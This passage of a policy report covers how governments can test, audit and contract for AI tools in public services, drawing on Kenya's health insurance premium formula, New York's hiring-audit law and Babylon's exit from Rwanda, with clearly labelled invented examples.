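A chatbot or clinic adviser gives no score to compare with a cut-off, and two different answers to the same question may both be acceptable. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 specialists helped to write, divides testing of such tools into four levels and sets a minimum for each that any organisation should be able to meet.

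| Level | What it asks | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Are the answers good? | 30 to 50 typical questions with ideal answers, two or three scoring criteria including one for safety, a pass mark and expert review |
| Product | Do people use it? | Automatic records of who tries it and who returns |
| User | Does it change what people know or do? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, an early warning sign of harm and a check outside the tool |
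| Impact | Does it improve lives? | A comparison group, a fixed version of the tool, a large enough sample and a record of costs |

A small benefits office can do the first level in a week or two. Counter staff write down 50 questions that people ask them, including confused and incomplete ones. An experienced caseworker writes the correct answer to each and cites the section of the law that supports it. Two colleagues then independently mark the chatbot's replies against those answers. To measure safety, they might count the replies that tell an eligible person not to apply. The office should ask the chatbot each question several times, because its replies can vary, and repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions.

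Fifty questions are a starting point. If the system answers all fifty well, the test shows only that its error rate is below about 6 percent, so an office that expects 10,000 enquiries a month could still give bad advice on 600 of them. The office can add to the list every question the system later gets wrong.

The second level suits a public office less well than a company. A company with a tutoring app wants pupils to come back, but a widow who learns how to claim her pension the first time she uses the office's chatbot has no reason to return. The office would do better to measure how many people finish their enquiry and how many then phone to ask the same thing. At the third level, it could check whether people who used the chatbot brought the right documents to their appointment.

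Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. The assistant in Nairobi, for example, improved officers' notes without clearly improving patients' health. Few ministries can run a trial of that kind alone, and the World Bank advises them to find a research partner and outside money. A ministry can still make such a trial possible by introducing the tool first in half its offices, chosen by lot. If it has too few offices for a fair comparison, it can choose officers or weeks by lot instead.

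### Testing in local languages

A chatbot that answers well in English or French may fail in the language that most claimants speak. Government AI institutes have begun to test for this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* describes joint tests in which Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity tasks to see whether a model's abilities changed in languages other than English.

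A ministry can use its 50 questions in the same way. Native speakers should write them as claimants would say them, with local names for the benefit and the mixture of languages that people use. Machine translation would tend to produce tidier sentences than claimants send. If people will speak to the tool, the ministry should record the questions in different accents and with some background noise.

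Suppose the chatbot answers 47 of the 50 questions correctly in English and 38 in the local language. It answers 37 correctly in both, ten only in English, one only in the local language and two in neither. The 11 questions it answers correctly in only one language show whether the gap could be due to chance. If the chatbot were equally good in both languages, each of the 11 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen only about 1 percent of the time. The ministry can conclude that the chatbot is weaker in the local language. Until the vendor has fixed this and the chatbot has passed a new test, people who write in that language should get the fixed menu of approved answers or help from a member of staff.

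## Relying on outside audits

Even a small test needs people to plan it and visit claimants. A ministry that cannot spare them may turn to an external audit, an examination by a body that neither sells the system nor runs it. An outside auditor can supply skills the ministry lacks, but it can also make a bad system look respectable. The ministry therefore needs to know who paid the auditor, what the auditor could examine, and whether anyone must act on the findings.

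### Who does the checking

| Auditor | Who pays | What it can see | What it can conclude | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor hired by the vendor | The vendor | Whatever the vendor shows it, sometimes including the code | Whether the product passed a chosen test on chosen data | No, and the vendor may keep a bad result private |
| Donor-funded consultant | A donor, though agencies also hire consultants themselves | Documents, staff and data that the agency agrees to share | Whether the design suits the country, and how to improve it | No, it advises its client |
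| State audit office | The public, through the state budget | Contracts, payments and official files, usually by legal right | Whether officials obeyed the law and spent money well, and sometimes whether the system works | Rarely, since it reports to parliament |
| Foreign regulator or testing institute | Another government | The version tested or sold in its own country | How that version performed there | Only in its own country |
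| Journalists and researchers | A newsroom, university or foundation | Public records, leaks, and what they obtain under information laws | Whether the official account fits the evidence | No, but they can publish |

A vendor may pay for its own audit without having anything to hide, just as companies pay the accountants who examine their books. But accountants can lose their licence for bad work, and few countries license AI auditors. The vendor can also choose which results to show. If an unfit system has a one-in-five chance of passing an audit that uses a small sample, a vendor that commissions five separate audits has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show buyers. A buyer should ask for a list of every audit the vendor has commissioned, including unpublished ones.

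State audit offices have the strongest right to see documents, and they can examine a whole government as well as a single system. City & State (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller, its chief auditor, found in 2025 that the state had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI. Many audit offices employ accountants and lawyers but no data scientists, so they are better at finding unlawful contracts than poorly fitted statistical models.

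Journalists and researchers depend on what is public. President Ruto, for example, compared the Social Health Authority's 33.7 million registered members with about eight million under Kenya's old insurance fund in 2022. Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026) found that official records listed about 15.5 million members and 14.5 million dependants under the old fund. Africa Check could not examine the new figure in the same way because the authority had published no breakdown, and a government spokesperson said the number came from a dashboard with limited access.

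Academic studies can collect objections that datasets do not contain. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026) reports interviews in which people involved in Kenya's health subsidies worried that the authority's formula would exclude poor families, invite manipulation and miss what communities regard as poverty. Such interviews can help an auditor decide where to look, but they cannot measure how many families the formula gets wrong.

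### Two reviews of Kenya's premium formula

Two outside bodies have examined the formula that sets premiums for Kenyan households without payslips. One examined it before the launch with the authority's cooperation, and the other did so after the launch with little cooperation.

The authority itself hired IDinsight for the earlier review, according to Lighthouse Reports. After months of work, IDinsight delivered its conclusions at the end of September 2024, days before the system went live. Africa Uncensored, which obtained the unpublished report, quotes it as describing the model as "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind the formula included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. It also predated several shocks to Kenyans' incomes.

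IDinsight declined to say how accurate the model was, because nobody had current data that represented the whole country. It was right to decline, because any percentage would have described only the households in the old survey, and officials would have quoted it as if it described the country.

IDinsight also proposed corrections to the model, using its own survey. The revised model first sorted households into low, middle and high income, then placed each in a narrower band. Fixed rules overrode some results, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or out of work into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings a month. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7 percent, but did not guarantee that the model would improve overall. It advised the authority to focus on managing the risks and to give people a way to contest their premiums.

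When the journalists later tested these repairs on the 2021 survey, the revised model put 47 percent of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54 percent under the original formula. IDinsight had used newer data and considered the 2021 survey out of date, so this result does not prove it wrong. But IDinsight had become one of the system's designers by proposing a new model and delivering its code. When a ministry asks its auditor to repair a system, it needs someone else to test the repair.

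The later review was a reconstruction. Lighthouse Reports and its partners never saw the authority's software, so they rebuilt the formula from its parts:

1. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the formula, the household facts it used and their weights.
2. The authority did not answer, so the reporters complained to Kenya's Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond.
3. In November the authority sent ten pages that contained the type of formula and the list of facts, but no weights.
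4. The reporters obtained the survey that the authority had used from the national statistics bureau. Some details of what households owned were missing from the public files, and the bureau supplied them separately.
5. They matched each fact to a survey question and calculated new weights.
6. They published their code, so that anyone can repeat the work or find a mistake in it.

The rebuilt formula overestimated what most of the poorest households consumed, as IDinsight had warned. This method suits a short formula fitted to public data, in a country with an information law and an official who enforces it. It would not work for a language model, or for a fraud score that a vendor built from private records. The method is also slow when the agency resists. The investigation took more than ten months, and the findings appeared in May 2026, 19 months after the launch. A state audit office with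 the legal power to demand the weights could skip most of these steps.

### Findings without power over the launch

The government received IDinsight's warning before the launch and went ahead anyway. Sources who spoke to Africa Uncensored described other warnings. One said the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the formula would work poorly for Kenyans' irregular earnings, and a former UN employee said the UN had advised against using the system in that form. Another described resistance inside the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place". Most of these sources are unnamed, but IDinsight's warning is in a written report whose date is undisputed.

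The government had reason to hurry because the old insurance fund was deep in debt. But by late September, it could only postpone a national scheme or ignore the report. If the report had arrived in June, the authority could have planned to charge every household without a payslip the legal minimum of 300 shillings until it had better data. According to Africa Check, the authority was still using the means test to set these premiums in November 2026.

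The state audit office could not stop the scheme either. Kenya's Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, found that the health ministry had bought the wider digital system without competition and on terms that denied the government control of it. Eastleigh Voice's *Ruto’s government has no control over Sh104bn SHA system it procured* reports that she also found nobody had consulted the public before the fees began. The Standard's *Gathungu says MPs have final say on her SHA ownership report* reports that when a senator asked her in March 2025 whether the insurance fund should be shut down, she replied that she had given her conclusions and that the matter was now "squarely before Parliament".

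Audit offices usually cannot cancel programmes, which is sensible because an auditor with that power would soon be auditing the results of her own decisions. But politicians must then decide whether to act on her findings, and they may belong to the same party as the minister. The findings also arrive after the government has signed the contract.

Even a correct audit changes little if nobody who controls the launch date has to respond to it. The ministry can address this by deciding, before it hires the auditor, what will happen if the result is bad. For a launch on 1 October, it might give the auditor the finished version on 1 April and require a report by 1 July. It would then publish a reply to every serious finding by 1 August. If a serious finding remained unresolved, the system could still run but could not stop a payment or raise a charge.

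A veto for the auditor would be a stronger safeguard, but it would let a contractor overrule an elected government, and a firm paid again for a second audit has some reason to find fault. A better rule would let the minister override a finding only in writing, with the auditor's report attached and published. A determined president could still have forced Kenya's formula through under that rule, but Kenyans could have read IDinsight's report in October 2024, when they received their first premiums.

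### Borrowing another regulator's assessment

Medicines agencies have a well-developed system for relying on outside assessments. Many countries cannot afford the chemists, doctors and factory inspectors needed to assess every new drug themselves. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices, a small agency can give significant weight to a stronger regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision.

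In a typical case, the manufacturer asks the small agency to approve a drug that a stronger regulator has already approved, and confirms that the product is the same. With the manufacturer's consent, the small agency reads the full assessment, including the unpublished parts. Its own staff concentrate on local matters, such as whether the tablets will survive a hot, humid warehouse and whether the leaflet is in the right language, and then approve or refuse the drug. When the WHO itself has assessed the medicine, participating countries aim to decide within 90 days.

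A government without AI testers can rely less on another country's audit of an AI system than on another country's approval of a drug. A drug is the same product everywhere, and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways, but an AI system's errors depend on the records it reads, which differ from one country to the next.

Suppose two countries buy the same record linkage software. The software links a record to the wrong person in 0.1 percent of cases when the record contains an identity number, and in 4 percent when it has to rely on names.

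| | Records with an identity number | Overall rate of false matches | False matches per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that tested the software | 98 percent | 0.18 percent | about 1,800 |
| Country relying on the test | 60 percent | 1.66 percent | about 16,600 |

The second country has nine times as many false matches, even though the foreign test was sound and the software is identical. Differences in language and law cause similar problems. A chatbot that explains one country's pension rules correctly will mislead a widow in a country with different rules, and it may also misunderstand her question.

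Updates can also make an audit out of date. A drug manufacturer has to report significant changes to the product or how it is made, and the regulator decides whether they need a new assessment. An AI vendor may change its model every few months without telling anyone. Even without an update, IDinsight points out, acceptable performance can decline from one quarter to the next because the people using a system and the ways they use it change over time.

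Some audit results carry over from one country to another. A flaw that lets an intruder read the database affects every country that runs that version. If a general-purpose model gives dangerous medical advice in English, a health ministry should worry about it in any language. Bad results carry over better than good ones. Software that mistakes one person for another in a country with tidy records will almost certainly do so where the records are worse, but a pass in the first country doesn't show that it will work in the second.

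Outside audits can still save a ministry some work. It can accept a foreign security test if the vendor confirms in writing, and again after each update, that the ministry's version and settings match those tested. But it has to measure wrongful flags in its own country. Fewer outside audits are also available than in medicine, because government AI institutes such as Singapore's mostly test general-purpose models, and few would ever examine a system for checking benefit claims.

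### New York's audit law

Governments can also require audits by law. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers private as well as public hiring, but it is one of the few audit requirements that researchers have studied closely, and its weaknesses could easily reappear in a law on benefits software.

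The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law requires employers to report the ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

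Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies when the software's output replaces or outweighs other considerations, so two firms with the same tool can reach opposite conclusions. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* could not determine how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have disliked the audit's result and kept it private. Publishing nothing can be cheaper, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit that shows discrimination could lead to a lawsuit that costs much more.

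*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the city's independence rules bar anyone from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or have a financial interest in a company that did. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The duty to arrange an audit falls on employers, most of whom rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's model or training data.

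In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits that they could find from the law's first 16 months. Auditors may use invented test data when real data is scarce, but some did so in ways that revealed nothing about hiring, including one who generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often could not tell whether any of it came from the company that posted the report. The date a tool was first used was missing from 86 percent of the audits, and without version numbers the researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next.

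In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor also left some applicants out of the ratios because their sex or race was unknown. Leaving them out can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the reported ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.27.

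Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under an extreme assumption, and 28 percent under a milder one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked this information for the great majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anything. A benefits ministry would have the same problem if it wanted error rates by language but had never recorded its claimants' languages.

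The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the responsible department's first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not used its own checklist or consulted the city's technology office.

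The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. The department refused to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found, and the comptroller could not force it to.

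The law has helped by creating a public record where there had been almost none, which gave researchers audits to examine. A government that wants more from an audit law should set a pass mark and decide for itself which systems the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that a public agency collect every audit on one website and keep the old ones, because some employers had replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address.

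### How to read an audit

The comptroller's staff found more in the same set of audits than the city did, which suggests that careful reading can reveal a good deal even without access to the software. An official with no technical training can look for seven things. The certificate below is invented, but it resembles those vendors attach to bids.

> Harrow Assurance has independently audited Tallymark, an AI system for reviewing benefit claims. In tests on 10,000 records, Tallymark was 95 percent accurate and treated men and women equally. It passed all our checks. This certificate is valid until December 2028.

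| What to look for | What the certificate contains | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | No version number | The vendor may be selling a different one |
| Population | "10,000 records" of unknown origin | They may come from another country or from invented claims |
| Errors by group | A statement about men and women, without figures | Speakers of a minority language could have far more wrongful flags |
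| Access | Nothing | Harrow may have run the software or only read the vendor's own results |
| Payer | Nothing, apart from the word "independently" | The vendor probably paid |
| Date | An expiry date but no test date | The tests could be years old |
| Unresolved findings | None | Harrow may have found nothing, or may have left its findings out |

The accuracy figure doesn't help either. The benefits system in the running example was also 95 percent accurate, but 73 percent of its flags were wrong.

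The ministry can send the vendor the seven questions before it spends anything on tests. Suppose the vendor replies that Harrow tested version 3.1 two years ago on private insurance claims from another country, that the vendor paid and supplied the results, and that two findings remain open. One is that the software often fails when a person's name has more than one spelling. The ministry is buying version 4.0. A tenth of its claimants appear in the registers under two spellings, so it learns more from this open finding than from the rest of the certificate, even if everything in the certificate is true.

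A useful audit often reports worse results than a useless one. Suppose another auditor reports that it ran version 4.0 on the ministry's own claims in June, and that home visits to 400 flagged people showed 31 percent of the flags to be wrong, rising to 52 percent among people whose names have two spellings. A minister may prefer Harrow's certificate, but the ministry could base a decision only on the other report. It could, for example, send every flag on a person with two spellings to a caseworker before the software goes any further.

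An auditor can answer all seven questions and still have done careless work. To check, the ministry can ask for the list of cases the auditor examined, pick 20 at random and reinvestigate them. If its staff agree with the auditor on all 20, the auditor is probably wrong in fewer than 15 percent of cases. That limit is loose, but the check would expose an auditor who never made the visits.

### Regional evaluators and verification agents

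A small country may need only two or three serious evaluations a year, too few to keep a specialist team busy, so several countries could share a team. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia did something similar for medicines in 2013, when they began assessing applications together while each still made its own decision.

The figures in this example are invented to show how such an arrangement might work. A team of eight costs $500,000 a year, including travel and computing, so ten countries pay $50,000 each. If each evaluation takes two people three months, the team can complete 16 a year. If each country has three systems, there would be 30 to evaluate, and the last would wait nearly two years. The countries would have to agree on an order in advance, with systems that can lead to a stopped payment or a higher charge ahead of chatbots and office tools.

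A shared team would see the same product in several countries, so it could warn one member about a fault it had found in another member's system. A vendor would also find it harder to refuse access to ten customers than to one. But a mistake in the team's method would affect all ten countries, and many governments could not lawfully send the team their citizens' records. The team would do better to run its tests at each ministry and leave the home visits to local staff. At $15 each, 380 visits would cost $5,700.

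The World Bank's *Technical Procurement Guidance for DPI and Integral Digital Services* (2026) suggests that governments that borrow for digital projects consider using an independent verification agent, an outside body that checks a supplier's work throughout the project. The agent can review code, try to break into the system and confirm that the supplier has delivered what the contract specifies. The Bank's sample budget includes a line for annual independent audits but gives no prices.

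The agent has influence because payments can depend on its checks. In the Bank's example, for a digital identity system, 20 percent of the payment depends on the system being available at least 99.5 percent of the time, and 10 percent on a security audit. On a $2 million contract, the agent would help decide whether the supplier received $600,000, so an agent that charged $80,000 a year could easily be worth the money.

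But the other payments in the example depend on response times, staff training and 90 days without a serious breakdown, not on whether the system is right about people. Kenya's premium formula could have met all these conditions while overcharging poor families. In the running example, the benefits system would wrongly flag 49,000 people. If the ministry stopped their $20 monthly benefits for two months while it checked, it would withhold $1.96 million from people entitled to it. An agent that measured only speed and availability would report no fault.

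A ministry can correct this by adding the district test of 19 flagged cases to the agent's duties and tying part of the payment to the result. Under the Bank's guidance, the agent reports to the project implementation unit, the temporary office that manages the loan. The ministry should also have the agent send each report to the national auditor on the same day. The unit's staff want to finish on time, and this would stop them from quietly setting aside a bad report. It would also leave the auditor with a copy after the unit closes at the end of the project.

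## What to require of the vendor

Tying part of a vendor's payment to an outside check works only if the contract lets the ministry withhold the money. The vendor usually has a better idea than the ministry of how often its system fails. The contract can partly make up for this by requiring the vendor to pay for failures and hand over the records that reveal them.

Two invented vendors, Northgate and Quill, both promise that at least 80 percent of their flags will be correct. Northgate's true figure is 86 percent and Quill's is 27 percent, but the ministry cannot know this. Each expects to produce 14,000 flags a year for a fee of $400,000. The ministry adds a term to the draft contract requiring the vendor to pay $50 for every wrongful flag beyond 20 percent of the total. Northgate expects to owe nothing. Quill would produce 10,220 wrongful flags, 7,420 more than the contract allows, and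 owe $371,000. It has to refuse the term, raise its price or fix its software, and either of the first two would warn the ministry about the product.

A signed promise about errors is less useful when the vendor has never tested its own system or expects nobody to count the errors, because such a vendor will sign whatever it is asked to. The ministry therefore also needs a way to count the errors.

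### Nine clauses

A ministry that requires evidence on local cases before awarding the contract avoids buying on the strength of a demonstration. It can have its three finalists run their software on one district's claims, using the ministry's own computers, and then visit a random sample of 100 claims flagged by each finalist to check them. At $15 a visit, the 300 visits cost $4,500. The tender should announce the test and the pass mark so that losing bidders cannot complain that they were surprised. A small company may need a few thousand dollars to cover its work on the test.

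The ministry needs direct access to logs and data so that it does not have to ask the vendor for evidence of the vendor's own faults. Each log entry should record the facts the software used, its version, the score, the cut-off and the officer's decision. The vendor should deliver a copy every month in a format that ordinary database software can open. The national auditor and anyone the ministry appoints need the same access, as well as the code and the weights. They can sign a confidentiality agreement that keeps the vendor's secrets from its competitors but still lets the government inspect the system. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials refused to release a system's code because the company held the rights to it.

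The contract should require notice and re-testing before any change, so that the ministry doesn't end up running a system it never approved. The vendor gives 30 days' notice, the ministry repeats its tests on the new version, and the old version stays available for another 60 days in case the new one fails. These terms must cover changes to cut-offs, data sources and the instructions given to a language model. Many vendors rent their language model from a larger company that retires old versions on its own timetable, so the contract should name the model and require the vendor to pass on any retirement notice the day it arrives. Urgent security repairs can go in at once and be tested afterwards.

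The ministry also needs to be able to make its own changes to the system. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Popular Report on National Government 2023* (2025) reports that Kenya collected 100.8 billion shillings through e-Citizen, its online payments platform, without full control of the system. The government relied on the supplier to configure the platform and add new services. The auditors also found that the platform's balances did not match the ledger or the revenue statements.

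The vendor should be required to give a reason for each output, so that an office can tell a claimant more than that the computer flagged her. For record linkage, the reason might be "matched to a car owner by name and year of birth; no identity number on file". For a scoring formula, it is the list of facts used and the points for each. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, so for these systems the vendor should supply the rule and the document the answer relies on, which an officer can look up. The ministry should settle this before signing the contract, because a vendor can charge heavily for adding it later.

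Without correction deadlines, a known fault can remain for months. The vendor might have one working day to lift a flag after an officer orders it, ten days to list everyone else the fault affected, and 30 days to repair the cause. The list matters most because few of those people will have complained. The ministry also needs a deadline for putting corrections into use. Kenya's health authority was still using its old premium formula more than a year after consultants had delivered revised code.

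Vendors' standard terms often limit their liability to a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. And when software wrongly stops a widow's pension, she loses the money, so the vendor can argue that the ministry has no loss to claim for. The contract can avoid that argument by setting a fixed sum that the vendor owes for each error. Fifty dollars might cover the two hours a caseworker spends reopening the file and something for the widow's trouble. Courts in many countries will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the harm, so the ministry should record how it reached the figure. The vendor should not pay for mistakes in the ministry's own records, because it would only raise its price to cover a risk it can't control. The ministry has to repay the widow at once, regardless of how much it recovers from the vendor or how long that takes.

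The contract should give the ministry ownership of the claimants' records, the software's outputs, the logs and every correction that caseworkers make, so that the ministry doesn't have to buy back its own files. The corrections are valuable because they are known right answers that a vendor could use to build its next product. If the ministry lets the vendor use them, it should ask for a lower price.

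A local dispute forum matters most for small claims, because a ministry that is owed $60,000 will not spend more than that on lawyers in London. Foreign vendors have a reason to want arbitration. They may distrust the courts of a country whose government they are suing, and a treaty that most countries have joined makes an arbitrator's award easier to enforce abroad than a court's judgment. A sensible compromise is arbitration in the ministry's capital under local law, with an agreed expert deciding smaller disputes within 30 days.

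The ninth clause covers exit. It requires the vendor to hand over the records, settings and documentation, keep the service running for six months at the current price, and let the ministry hire the vendor's local staff. The ministry should rehearse the handover once a year by having someone other than the vendor load the latest copy onto a different machine and process 100 cases. An untested copy may be unusable, for example because its tables are unlabelled.

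### Babylon's collapse and Rwanda

In 2023 Rwanda lost a vendor, the British company Babylon Health, for reasons that had little to do with Rwanda. The company had offered telephone consultations with nurses and doctors there since 2016 under the name Babyl. Patients could register from a basic mobile phone and receive codes for prescriptions and laboratory tests by text message. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with the company, and more than two million people registered.

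Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion. It kept losing money, mainly in its much larger American and British businesses, and collapsed in August 2023. Another company bought the British business. The Rwandan service closed with most of its ten-year term remaining.

No accuracy test would have predicted this, and a liability clause would have been worth little, because a ministry with a claim against a bankrupt company is one creditor among many. Whoever takes charge of the company may also stop any service that loses money. The ministry therefore needs protections that are in place while the vendor is still solvent, such as the monthly copy of the records and registration of the service's telephone number in the ministry's name. The ministry can also require the vendor to send its accounts every quarter and to give warning if its cash would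 last less than six months. A bank guarantee for six months' running costs, $120,000 if the service costs $20,000 a month, would pay for switching to another supplier.

Vendors often offer software escrow instead, in which an independent firm holds a copy of the code and releases it if the vendor fails. This helps a government that has engineers. It would not have kept Babyl's telephone service running, because nurses and doctors did most of the work. To keep such a service open, a ministry would need the patients' records and the means to employ those staff the week after the vendor fails.

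### Ways of paying

A badly designed fee can undo all nine clauses. In the running example, the benefits ministry's system has a loose setting and a strict one. The loose setting flags 67,000 people, 49,000 of them wrongly, and the strict setting flags 13,960, 1,960 of them wrongly. Suppose the ministry runs one review a year and stops payments to everyone flagged. The benefit is $20 a month, so each removal appears to save $240 a year. The table shows what the vendor would earn.

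| Way of paying | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 for each case removed | $670,000 | $139,600 |
| 10 percent of a year's savings | $1,608,000 | $335,040 |
| $240,000 fixed, and $160,000 if the flags pass a random re-check | $240,000 | $400,000 |

If the vendor is paid a fee for each case removed, it earns $530,400 more from the loose setting, and $490,000 of its income comes from wrongful flags. If it is paid a share of savings, the gap in earnings between the settings is wider. The ministry would record $16.1 million in savings under the loose setting, but $11.8 million of that would be money withheld from people entitled to it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because an engineer choosing a cut-off only has to notice which choice brings in revenue.

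Some contracts might cancel the fee for anyone who wins an appeal. If a third of the 49,000 people who were entitled to their money win one, the vendor still keeps its fee for the other 32,700 or so, and it now gains whenever appeals become harder.

A fixed fee removes the temptation but gives the vendor no reason to improve. The arrangement in the last row of the table does give it a reason. The ministry withholds $160,000 until someone with no stake in the savings has investigated 380 randomly chosen flags from scratch. It releases the money if at least 304 of them (80 percent) are correct. The strict setting, where 86 percent of flags are correct, would pass more than 99 times in 100, while the loose setting would almost never pass.

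A vendor could still pass by flagging only a few blatant cases, so the ministry should choose the cut-off itself. Withholding payment also raises bids. A small firm that borrows at 20 percent a year and waits six months for its $160,000 will pay $16,000 in interest and add that to its bid. The ministry can reduce this cost by starting the re-check as soon as the review ends.

Other systems need the same scrutiny. If a ministry pays for its chatbot by the message, the vendor earns three times as much when the chatbot takes six messages to answer a question as when it takes two.

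### Kenya's health platform

Kenya's contract for the software behind its national health insurance left out several of these protections. The buyer was the health ministry's State Department for Medical Services, and the price was 104.8 billion shillings, or roughly $800 million. The seller was a consortium led by the telecoms company Safaricom, with Apeiro Limited and Konvergenz Network Solutions as the other members, according to *We smell a rat* (Thiong'o, 2024). The platform registers members, handles hospitals' claims and traces medicines, so the contract covers far more than the formula that sets premiums.

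A buyer cannot show that a vendor fell short unless the contract states how much the vendor must deliver. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on State Department for Medical Services*, signed in December 2024, found that the contract did not state how many health facilities would get the system. It set aside 7 billion shillings for training, support and customer education without stating how many health workers the consortium would train. The ministry had also chosen the consortium without competition, and had not included the purchase in its procurement plan or its medium-term budget.

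The consortium hosts the software and keeps ownership of the system, its components and all the intellectual property. Only the infrastructure passes to the ministry. Renting software like this is common and often sensible for a government with few engineers, but it makes the exit terms more important.

The auditors also object to clause 16.2.5(c), which forbids the ministry, health agencies and users to access the system "in order to build a product or service which competes with the system". They read this as a ban on developing any rival system, but it restricts only access to the existing one. Software companies often use such terms to stop customers from copying their products, and on that reading Kenya could build a replacement from scratch. But the clause also mentions undertaking "similar functionalities", and the ministry would have to access the old system to move its data to a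 new one. One added sentence would have removed the doubt by stating that nothing in the contract prevents the ministry from building or buying another system, or from using its own data to do so.

Arbitrators would settle any disagreement about what the clause means under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration. The auditors argue that disputes should go to Kenya's procurement review board. That board mainly hears complaints about how a government body awarded a contract, so it may not suit a dispute over how a contract is performed. Arbitration in Nairobi, which has an international arbitration centre, would have been the more obvious alternative.

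### Who pays for the platform

The consortium proposed to recover its money over ten years from three fees: 2.5 percent of members' contributions, 5 percent of health facilities' claims, and 1.5 percent for tracing medicines. It projected that these would raise 111 billion shillings. The money would go into an account held by an agent whom both sides appoint, but the contract did not disclose who could sign for the account. The auditors found no survey to show that the fees would raise enough. A shortfall of about 6 percent would leave them below the contract price. By August 2026, only 5 million of the scheme's 32.2 million members were paying premiums.

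The government replies that it paid nothing up front. David Ndii, who chairs the president's council of economic advisers, said it had not spent a single shilling and that the 104 billion was user fees payable over ten years (Kenyans.co.ke, *David Ndii Dismisses Reports That Govt Spent Ksh104 Billion on SHA System*). President Ruto has compared the arrangement to a public-private partnership in which companies invest first and earn their money as they provide the service. Kahenda (2026), in *Ruto: State did not pay Sh104b for SHA system*, also quotes the head of the Digital Health Agency, the state body that runs the platform, as saying the providers had received only 500 million shillings so far.

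This answers headlines such as *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* (Ndungu, 2025). It is also a fair defence of the payment method, because a poor government is usually better off paying as it goes than paying up front for software that may never work. But spreading the cost over ten years does not remove it. KELIN's *Auditor General's findings on the Social Health Authority (SHA)* (2025), a statement by a Kenyan legal rights organisation and an anti-corruption alliance, argues that taxpayers bear the cost and that hospitals will pass the fees on to patients.

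A buyer who pays by use needs a count of uses that both sides accept. Ndii put the charge at about 50 shillings per hospital visit, based on 10 billion shillings a year, which implies 200 million visits. But the platform processes about 26,000 claims a day, or 9.5 million a year, which would put the charge at more than 1,000 shillings per claim. Neither figure is the true charge, because many visits may never produce a claim and part of the money comes from contributions.

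The government charged hospitals less than the consortium had proposed. Regulations published in April 2025 set a fee of 2 percent of each claim, up to 5,000 shillings, which hospitals pay to the Digital Health Agency. *Duale Breaks Silence on Controversial 2% Digital Health Fee* (Kamau, 2026) reports that the health minister, Aden Duale, defended it as a public charge for a public system, open to audit like any other state revenue. In *SHA's 2 per cent hospital deduction sparks court battle over digital project* (Kahenda, 2026), unnamed healthcare providers said they lose 2,000 shillings on a claim of 100,000 and cannot lawfully raise the price. They also wanted the unpublished figures for how much the agency had collected and how much it had passed to the consortium and its subcontractors.

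Another weakness of paying the vendor a percentage of claims is that it earns more when claims are inflated. Under the consortium's original proposal, if a hospital had inflated a claim from 100,000 to 200,000 shillings, the fee would have risen from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. There is no evidence that anyone let false claims through for this reason. Kahenda reports that the platform has helped recover about 300 million shillings from fraudulent claims, but the fee does not reward that work.

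### What parliament and the court could change

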